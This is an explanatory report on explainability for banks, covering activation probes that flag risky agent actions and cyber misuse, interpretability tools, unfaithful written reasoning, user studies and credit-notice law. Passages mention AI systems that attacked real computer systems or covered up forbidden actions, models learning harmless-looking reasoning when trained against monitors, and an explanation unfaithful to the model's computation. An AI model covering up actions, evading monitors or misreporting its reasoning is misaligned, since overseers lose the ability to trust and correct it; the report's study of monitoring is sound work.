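An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as a database search or a trading system. Its logs show a mistake only after it has happened. In October, Mannix (2026) reported in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* on the British bank's research system, which flags when an agent may be about to do something risky. Days later, two of the bank's analysts discussed their monitoring method on a podcast, in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026). The method appears to be the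 one that Tatsat and Shater (2026) had described in May in *Beyond the Black Box*. Banks have reason to develop such methods themselves, since US guidance on banks' models excludes generative AI.

Before each step the agent takes, the software averages the activations for the last 32 tokens and passes them through SAEs at several layers. One probe then predicts whether the step requires a tool. Another predicts whether the next tool action is low, medium or high risk. Looking something up is low-risk, for example, while logging in to an account or sending a message to an outsider is high-risk. A bank could pause the agent if the first probe predicts that a tool is needed but the agent is about to answer without one. It could also require a person to approve any action that the second probe classifies as high-risk.

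Tatsat and Shater tested the probes on public records of agents' work, using two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. The first probe was right on 75% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71% for Gemma, compared with about half for guessing. When they replayed 760 tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions.

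The risk probe was 90% accurate for GPT-OSS, but a probe that always answered "low" would have been right 89% of the time, because 876 of the 987 tool actions in the test were low-risk. The probe's results on the 69 high-risk actions are more useful. It identified 49 of them but rated 17 as low-risk, so a bank couldn't rely on it alone to stop a dangerous payment.

Performance also depended on the setting. On a second benchmark, which the probes hadn't trained on, the tool-need probe agreed with the correct answer on 88% of steps for GPT-OSS and 78% for Gemma. But the agents behaved very differently there, with Gemma calling a tool on 98.5% of the steps that needed none. Tatsat and Shater conclude that a team has to reset the alert thresholds for each new set of tools. They also warn that internal features may change with a new version of the model or a differently trained SAE.

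Plain probes were more accurate than SAE probes on the main test data, as in most of the 2025 studies. Tatsat and Shater keep the SAEs because an auditor can ask which internal features caused a warning. The top features for Gemma's risk probe concern passwords, logins and accounts. These are easy to understand but unsurprising, because the rating scheme counts authentication as high-risk. The top features for the tool-need probe have labels such as "legal and formal language" and "punctuation, numbers, list sequences", which would help an auditor little in understanding an alert.

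Setting a probe's ten most important internal features to zero changed the probe's answer on 4 of 10 steps for GPT-OSS. For Gemma, zeroing 200 features changed the answer on only 1 of 10. This test shows which features the probe relies on, but not which ones the agent relies on. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also reports that a probe can predict from activations whether a model will call a tool. Its evidence bears more directly on the agent's own decision, because altering those activations can reverse the choice.

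### Probes in released models

Developers of large models use probes mainly to catch misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that Google has put such probes into the public versions of Gemini. They tested their probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from questions asked by people defending their own systems.

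A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations in order to answer. The Google team's best probes were about as accurate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two produced fewer errors than either method alone, although the error bars were wide. The combined system uses the probe's answer when its score is very high or very low, and sends the uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

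Long inputs caused trouble for basic probes, which score every token and average the scores. Suppose a harmful passage of 20 tokens scores 5 per token, all other tokens score −0.5, and the probe flags any average above zero. The average is 0.6 in a prompt of 100 tokens, which the probe flags, but −0.49 in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, which it misses. Kramár and colleagues instead use the highest scores, or the highest average over a short stretch of tokens, so that harmless text can't dilute the signal. Even so, their techniques did little against attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

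Reflection AI, another developer, gives more detail about running costs. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe with about 350,000 weights for the company's Beam model. It updates a running summary at every token, so it can respond to earlier messages and can raise an alert in the middle of an answer. They compared it with several language models that read the text, including Kimi K3, after setting each method to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in validation data:

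| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected in agent sessions | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Single harmful requests detected | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Single harmless security requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The probe is clearly better at finding harmful passages within long sessions, which it was built to do. On single requests, Alfano and colleagues found that the text monitors did better at equally low false-alarm rates. The comparison is also between a probe trained on about a million labelled passages and a general model with a prompt. At Rakuten, most of that kind of advantage disappeared when the comparison was with a fine-tuned model. The labels came from a language model, which left passages unlabelled if it couldn't classify them firmly. The tests skip those passages, so the 93.1% excludes the most ambiguous cases.

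Running the probe on the same graphics processors as Beam cut output by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a processor just for the probe reduced the loss of output to 0.6%.

Alfano and colleagues list similar probes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic also inspects its models' internals to investigate incidents. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. It explains that such investigations often depend on the model's internal state when it acted.

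All these developers have full access to their models and use probes to enforce their rules. A company that uses a hosted model normally can't add a probe for its own rules, such as a ban on giving tax advice.

### Tools for closer study

A probe tests for something chosen in advance. Researchers use other tools to find out how a model arrives at a particular answer, and most of these also need the weights. TransformerLens is a Python library that loads an open language model, saves the activations at any point in it, and lets the user replace some of them to see how the output changes. The nnsight library does this for a wider range of neural networks. It can also run experiments on shared remote machines that host large open models, which helps teams without enough graphics processors of their own.

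Neuronpedia is a website for browsing the internal features of published SAEs. A visitor can read a feature's label, see the passages that activate it most, and in some models strengthen or weaken it and see how the text changes. Kantamneni and colleagues chose one of their SAEs because Neuronpedia had descriptions of its features. The site is a sensible place for a validator to start because it requires no programming. However, it covers only models and SAEs that someone has already processed.

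Circuit tracing is meant to explain one answer by connecting the model's internal features. The software replaces parts of the model with a more readable stand-in and draws a graph of which features influenced which others. When one of Anthropic's models was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activated features for Texas, which raised the probability of "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, the answer became "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step of identifying the state. But the stand-in only approximates the model, so Rudin's objection to imitations of black boxes applies to it. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers also got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

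The leading laboratories have become less ambitious about interpreting their models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Smith and several co-authors report that Google DeepMind's team has moved from reverse-engineering whole models to solving practical problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team had aimed to understand its models' mechanisms completely but now puts more effort into safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A company that only uses language models shouldn't plan on having a full account of how one works soon.

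### Language models designed to be readable

Some developers try to make models readable from the start. In an ordinary network, nearly every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models with almost all of these connections fixed at zero, so that a person could trace the few that remained. One model had to close a string in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The part of the model that did this was small enough to describe in full. Some units detected a quotation mark and whether it was single or double, and a later step copied that information to the end of the string.

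These weight-sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. A service that now spends $1,000 a day running its model would spend at least $100,000 a day. The researchers also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of active connections, far fewer than the 8 billion weights in Rakuten's sidecar.

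In a concept-based model, an ordinary network processes the text but has to express its result as a set of concepts, such as "legal language" or "refusal", before it predicts the next token. The prediction is a sum of contributions from the concepts, much like an EBM's score, and an operator can switch a concept off. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, has about 33,000 concepts with labels that its developers supplied and about 100,000 more that it found in training. Another component carries whatever the concepts leave out.

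Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B performs in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. This suggests that the design doesn't severely hurt performance, but measuring the effect of the concepts would require a comparison with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data. The model is also only partly a glass box. A reader can see that the concept "legal language" contributed to a word, but the network that computes how strongly to activate the concept is as opaque as any other.

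### Why written reasoning is not a glass box

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers who are shown this text don't need access to the weights to read it. The reasoning is more output from the same black box, though it looks like a record of the calculation. The model computes each word of the reasoning, and later each word of the answer, through activations that the text doesn't show.

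A language model's explanation of its answer can differ from how it computed that answer, even in simple arithmetic. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the approximate total and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. This post-hoc explanation is fluent but not faithful to the computation the researchers traced. A lender that asks a language model why it recommended refusing a loan may likewise get reasons that sound right for any such applicant but don't reflect how the model reached its recommendation.

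A team can test how much a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing a figure in the reasoning and having the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't depend on that figure. A changed answer shows that the reasoning had an effect, though the reasoning may still leave out other influences.

Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring. Alfano and colleagues cite research in which it revealed misconduct that was harder to detect from a model's actions and final answers. They also note that training a model against the monitor can make its written reasoning less reliable, since the model can learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without behaving any better.

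Newer models may also need less written reasoning to solve problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and therefore considers it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Developers can do that with their own models, but most customers of hosted models can see only the text.

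## Do explanations help the people who use them?

Even a faithful explanation can be useless to a loan officer who reads it. An explanation could help the officer understand the model well enough to predict its answers, trust it more, notice its mistakes, or make better lending decisions. One of these benefits can come without the others. For example, an officer who trusts a model more may follow its bad advice as readily as its good advice. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies typically measure how well people perform a task, whether they trust the model at the right times, or what they report about their own understanding and trust. A good result on one measure is weak evidence about the others.

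### Better decisions

Researchers measure what an explanation adds by comparing people who see only a model's predictions with people who also see explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments of this kind with 7,706 participants in total. Explanations improved average scores by 0.09 standard deviations, which is less than one percentage point if individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In a separate comparison, people who had both predictions and explanations outperformed people who had no AI by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions.

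Even 0.09 may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with the lowest risk, which could easily be chance. Feature attributions did slightly better than examples of similar cases, and counterfactuals had no measurable effect, but the differences between the three types could also be chance. Counterfactuals are easy to check against a model, but that apparently didn't make them more useful here. However, these participants were classifying cases, not looking for a way to get a loan. Most of the studies used post-hoc explanations, so they provide little evidence of how well people decide with a glass-box model.

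A larger analysis from October 2026 looks more favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and read experiments on people working with generative AI, and the agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53, and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. But the comparison involving explanations is between different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had easier tasks or more capable participants. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the result may not apply to credit scoring.

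In the 171 results that included the AI's performance on its own, the person and the AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone, by 0.35. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found the same pattern in 74 studies. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to those 74 studies and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each case. They then compared results with and without this feedback:

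| | Person and AI, compared with the better of the two | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | 148 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | 24 |

The pattern is plausible, because a person who never finds out which predictions were wrong can't learn which explanations to distrust. But the positive figure is uncertain (plausible range −0.18 to 0.48), and none of the studies varied feedback within one experiment. A loan officer is in much the same position as the participants without feedback, because defaults can take two years to appear. A lender could give officers feedback sooner by having them practise on old applications with known outcomes.

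Bansal and others (2021) studied whether explanations make a person and an AI more accurate together. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites their work as evidence that showing the model's confidence can work about as well as dedicated explanation methods. A confidence score is usually easier to produce than an explanation, which is a reason to try it first.

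### Following the model too often, or too rarely

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, or letting it make a decision it shouldn't. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right.

Explanations can change how often people follow a model without making them more accurate. Suppose a loan officer judges 100 applications, then sees the model's answers and can switch to them. The officer and the model agree on 70 applications and are right about 60 of those. On the other 30, the officer switches as follows:

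| | Applications | Switches without explanations | Switches with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, officer wrong | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Model wrong, officer right | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Without explanations, the officer gets 60 + 10 + 8 = 78 answers right. With them, the officer switches twice as often but still gets 60 + 16 + 2 = 78 right. The model alone would have got 80 right, and an officer who always knew when to switch would have got 90. Researchers who counted only the switches could report that explanations doubled the model's influence and miss that the officer's accuracy didn't improve. Many studies do measure the two kinds of error separately, judging by the measures listed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

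*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for tabular data. In its experiment, 320 people made predictions about census records or students with help from an AI. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation from a language model in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People relied on the predictions more with neutral explanations than with none, but the style had no significant effect on accuracy. Reliance fell again with the extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. A lender that uses a language model to explain its credit model's decisions could see the same increase in agreement without better decisions.

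Participants in another experiment relied on the AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), they were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was usually right about 76% of the time, so if it performed as usual, they would have done much better by copying it every time. The explanations did not improve their accuracy, but their confidence rose during the experiment.

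*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), which tested rules, feature importance and counterfactuals, also found that confidence could rise without accuracy improving. Rules tended to make people more confident in their decisions, but one group's average score was 2.27 before seeing the rules and 2.23 afterwards. Among people who believed the AI was less accurate, counterfactuals increased agreement with it from 3.16 to 3.48, which a team would not want if the AI really was unreliable.

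The two main ways designers can reduce over-reliance are to show how certain the model is and to make people consider the evidence themselves, for instance by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

### Trust

Explanations are weakly associated with more trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20, which means that explainability accounts for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation in trust. The studies covered both glass-box models and post-hoc methods, and 60 of them measured trust mainly with questionnaires. The correlation doesn't show whether the systems deserved the trust.

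People can also trust a system for reasons unrelated to its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that gave residents detailed breakdowns of how a tool calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the openness, but they trusted the tool mainly because it was built by researchers rather than a for-profit company.

### Reading a glass-box model

The main experiments on glass-box models are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The first experiment randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups, one of which had no model. The other four had a model with either two or eight features, and saw either its predictions alone or its coefficients as well. The two models gave identical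 rounded predictions for every apartment in the experiment, so any difference between these four groups came from the presentation.

Participants practised on ten apartments and saw their actual prices. For each of twelve more, they estimated what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

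People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its answers, so transparency improved understanding. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have helped because the model was more accurate than they were. On the two unusual apartments, they were less likely to correct the model than people who saw only its predictions.

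The later experiments suggest that the extra information distracted people from the apartment. In the third, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, participants saw a note that the apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of the visible model essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also reexamined the first two experiments and found that people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at several tasks, including estimating prices. A lender with a large EBM could therefore show officers only the few largest contributions to a score and warn them when an application is unlike most of the training data.

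These participants were members of the public. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists. They gave 11 of them census data with a trained model, and had 6 use InterpretML's GAMs and 5 use SHAP with a LightGBM model. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, and they counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as spotting one:

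| Problem | Spotted by |
|---|---|
| The model was trained on data from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty errors were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages were filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer had three names | 1 of 11 |

The people whose missing ages were filled in as 38 had high incomes, so the age curve had a spike at 38. One participant noticed the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular, much as the Viennese participants trusted the researchers.

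Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those who used the GAMs answered questions about the graphs more accurately than those who used SHAP, with more confidence and less mental effort. This is the most direct evidence here that people find a glass-box model easier to read than a post-hoc explanation. The comparison is reasonably fair because the two models were about equally accurate. However, Nori and Caruana, who co-wrote the study, helped develop the tool that did better.

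About half of the survey participants saw explanations with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared the most important. They found the model less reasonable than the others did, and GAM users were more sceptical than SHAP users. But the false explanations didn't significantly change people's ratings of whether the model was ready for release. Across all groups, about two thirds gave a rating above neutral. Many relied on intuition or good performance figures, and some made up stories to justify what they saw. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

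### Why the results conflict

Results differ partly because the participants differ. Vaccaro and colleagues found that paid online workers generally gained less from AI than other participants. An online worker who has never priced a New York apartment may not know which features are suspicious, whereas an experienced underwriter may recognise an odd application at once. Expertise in machine learning isn't enough, since most of the data scientists missed the filled-in ages.

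How much an explanation can help also depends on the task. If people who see only the prediction are already right 95% of the time, an explanation can add at most five percentage points. Explanations can help more when they draw attention to evidence that people can judge for themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments with text and estimates that better use of the information in the texts could raise accuracy by roughly 10% in one and 15% in the other, compared with seeing only the AI's prediction. In the experiment that asked people to spot deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions. An attribution such as "credit use: +0.9" gives a loan officer less to check, because the officer already knows the applicant's credit use and can't easily tell whether 0.9 is too much.

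Results also conflict when researchers ask people whether an explanation helped instead of measuring how well they perform the task. Participants may like an explanation because it is clear or reassuring, even when the prediction is wrong.

### Who uses explanations

Developers seem to be the main users of explanations inside organisations, according to a 2020 study by Bhatt and others cited in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024). A July 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues had 43 respondents, of whom 18 used glass-box models and nine used only those. Asked how they checked that their explanations were correct, some of these nine answered that the model was interpretable in itself. The sample is too small to show how common glass-box models are in industry.

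If data scientists are the main users, the results of Kaur and colleagues matter more than those of experiments with the public. Reviewers can miss a fault even when a graph shows the model faithfully, so a team also needs to know whether its reviewers can read the graph. Chen and colleagues recommend testing each explanation method on a specific task, such as detecting one kind of bug. A lender could plant a fault in a copy of its data, train a model on it, and count how many reviewers find the fault with an EBM's curves, with SHAP, or with neither.

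### Fitting explanations to their readers

BMW staff use a black-box model when handling goodwill claims, in which a customer asks the company to help pay for a repair. The model suggests what share of the labour and parts BMW should cover. Haas and colleagues, two of whom worked at BMW, designed post-hoc explanations for the model and surveyed 23 people: 11 who used its suggestions, 6 who built such systems, and 6 who scrutinised them, including managers and business specialists.

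People in every group preferred explanations of single cases, and text was more popular than graphs. The researchers had expected people to prefer rules, because the company already had a rule-based system, and managers to want an overview of the whole model. One of the four designs was a text that ranked the important features and added some of the decision logic, but didn't show how much each feature mattered. It received about half of all choices, and nearly two thirds of those made by the staff who assessed claims. In an earlier survey that described the explanation methods only in words, people had rated them all useful, with little preference between them. The researchers got clearer answers once they showed realistic examples.

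The typical respondent agreed that the explanations increased their trust and would speed up their work, but the survey didn't measure the speed or quality of their decisions. The typical respondent also agreed that they would follow the model's suggestion because of the explanation, which could be a sign of over-reliance. Haas and colleagues suggest monitoring whether assessors nearly always accept or nearly always reject the model's suggestions.

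A glass-box model can also be adapted to different readers, because many versions of it may be about equally accurate. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues trained 92 versions of an EBM that predicted bicycle rentals. The versions differed in which features they included, how many pair terms they had, how detailed their curves were, and which curves had to be monotonic. The 108 participants, all with management experience, rated how helpful several versions were. For 53 of them, software used the ratings to pick further versions and settle on a final one. The other 55 got a version at random.

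The 53 people ended up with 44 different versions, which Rosenberger and colleagues take as a sign of distinct individual needs. That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because 53 random picks from 92 versions would produce about 40 different ones on average. The ratings are better evidence. For example, some people consistently favored requiring both the temperature and wind speed curves to be monotonic, while others consistently opposed it.

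Personalisation didn't improve the participants' work. Each participant wrote five business insights based on their model, and the researchers scored each insight out of 6. The average was 1.82 with a personalised model and 1.88 with a random one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated their models as very useful, although most of their insights simply described the graphs.

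Personalising a glass-box model also changes the model itself. If a lender gave each loan officer a preferred version, two officers could give the same applicant different scores and reasons. It would be safer to use one model for every decision and personalise only how much of it each officer sees.

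## Which explanations do law and regulators require?

A company can choose explanations that suit its own staff, but other people have legal claims to an explanation. A refused applicant has a right to the reasons for the decision. A bank's supervisor looks for documents showing that the bank understands and controls the model as a whole. An organisation that uses someone else's model needs instructions so that its staff know what a score means and when to overrule it.

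These duties call for different explanations. A lender may only have to tell the applicant "share of revolving credit in use", but a supervisor cannot judge from those words whether the model works. The complete tables of a large EBM would help the supervisor's experts but overwhelm the applicant. A loan officer would not learn from either explanation that the model does badly on people with short credit histories.

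### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that turns down an applicant to give a statement of its reasons, called an adverse action notice. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision, and it can either include the reasons or explain how to ask for them.

A lender's reasons for adverse action have to be specific. BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, a forum page for bank staff, quotes the regulation, which doesn't let a lender simply cite its internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score.

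In its official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help. If an applicant passes the model but a loan officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

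However, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining further. It also doesn't have to reveal the model or suggest a change that would lead to approval.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on outside information, such as a credit report, to disclose this. If the lender used a credit score, it also has to disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. Those factors don't count as reasons for the refusal, because the lender may have refused for another reason.

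### From a scorecard to a letter

The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar. Here is the applicant with 348 points again, with a pass mark of 365 and invented averages:

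| Characteristic | Applicant | Those who just passed | Shortfall | All applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate | −11 | −9 | 2 | +4 | 15 |
| Average months on file | −13 | −6 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Share of revolving credit in use | −13 | −3 | 10 | −1 | 12 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 0 | −1 | None | +1 | 1 |

If the lender gives two reasons, comparing the applicant with people who just passed produces credit use and months on file, while comparing the applicant with all applicants produces the external estimate and months on file. Both letters follow an approved method, but only the first mentions credit use, which the applicant could reduce. The first letter is probably more useful to someone who wants to apply again.

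An EBM makes the comparison with all applicants almost automatically, because each of its curves averages zero over the training data. In the earlier three-feature example, credit use added 0.9 to the log-odds of default, income added 0.4 and length of history subtracted 0.3. The reasons are therefore credit use and income, in that order, and length of history isn't a reason because it counted in the applicant's favour.

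The training data often include only people who received loans, so the lender may have to recalculate the averages for all applicants. Pair terms are harder to handle. If a term that combines credit use and length of history contributed to the refusal, the lender has to decide whether to name one feature or both. The CFPB's interpretation doesn't cover this case.

### Where SHAP can produce the wrong reasons

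A lender with a gradient-boosted model can rank SHAP values instead. For a scorecard, SHAP values equal the shortfalls in the table if the background data are the matching comparison group and SHAP fills in unknown features at random. For a model with interactions, the ranking depends more on how the lender calculates it, and several of the faults described earlier become legal problems.

The notice can omit a principal reason if the background data is poorly chosen or if SHAP assigns a value of zero to the feature that decided the prediction. If SHAP assigns a nonzero value to a related column that the model never uses, the notice may name a factor the lender never scored.

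Some accurate reasons are useless to the applicant. For example, if a language model has turned an applicant's job description into 30 numbers, SHAP may rank the seventeenth number as the most important, and no applicant could make sense of that.

The *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) from FinRegLab, a financial technology research organisation, advises lenders to check how reliable an explanation technique is in the setting where they use it. One possible check is to set the factors named in a rejected applicant's notice to values typical of people who narrowly passed, then rerun the model. If the score barely moves, the notice probably gives the wrong reasons.

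### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB used to give more direct advice about black boxes. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from explaining refusals. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. For example, if an algorithm refused an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague, even if the lender treated profession as a guide to future income.

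The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) quotes the bureau's notice, which calls the withdrawals "not necessarily final". Until its review ends, the bureau does not intend to enforce or rely on the guidance.

The circulars never imposed requirements of their own, and the duty to give specific, accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B. The bureau amended Regulation B from July 21, 2026, but the law firm Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) does not list notices among the three main changes. A lender with a black-box model must therefore still give the same reasons. It no longer has the bureau's guidance on difficult cases and probably faces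 less pressure from the bureau over them, although state attorneys general and bank regulators can also enforce the law.

From January 1, 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Seeing the data lets customers catch errors that the stated reasons for a refusal don't reveal. For example, a notice may correctly list credit use as the reason without showing that the lender had 70% on file when the true figure was 25%.

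### Explaining a credit score in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means for credit scores in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found the customer's credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran the check, argued that the details were a trade secret.

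The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

A company can do this for a black box by changing the data and rerunning the model. But a company that sent a customer every table in its EBM would probably not comply, even though the model is a glass box.

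The court also rejected an automatic exemption for trade secrets. A company that believes a full explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer can see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives another right to people significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk AI system, such as one that scores creditworthiness. They can ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Regulation B doesn't require an explanation of the system's role. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the GDPR may already provide much of it for fully automated refusals.

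### What a bank shows its supervisor

On April 17, 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk management, which covers how banks validate, monitor and document their models. The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve announced the change in a letter known as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaces SR 11-7 from 2011. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

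Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, validators assess a model's "conceptual soundness" by examining and documenting its design, assumptions and data. They may be able to judge some models by their theory, but the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. A bank can therefore support a boosted model with SHAP plots and a comparison with an EBM. The agencies also describe "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model and have enough independence and standing to get it changed.

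A glass-box model may need less of this work, because the agencies treat complexity as a source of risk and expect closer scrutiny of riskier models. Their definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on statistical theory. A hand-written list of refusal rules could therefore fall outside the guidance, but a scorecard is probably covered because its points come from a statistical method.

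The guidance has little force of its own. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", and the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) repeats this. The agencies can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. In August, the OCC and FDIC told examiners to focus on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. A bank with little validation documentation probably faces less risk of criticism from its examiners than it did under SR 11-7.

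The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". This exclusion applies to a language model that reads applications and drafts recommendations, but presumably not to a neural network that only predicts defaults from a table. The agencies leave each bank to choose suitable controls for the excluded models.

### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

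The OCC addressed part of this gap on November 4, 2026, when it announced a framework for its examiners in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" (SI) is the agency's new name for AI. The OCC defines it as the technologies that the term "Artificial Intelligence" used to cover, together with "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities of those technologies". This definition includes an ordinary customer service chatbot, although "superintelligence" normally means AI far more capable than people. It probably also includes a boosted credit model, but the OCC notes that the April guidance applies to such models and describes the new framework as "more applicable to generative and agentic SI".

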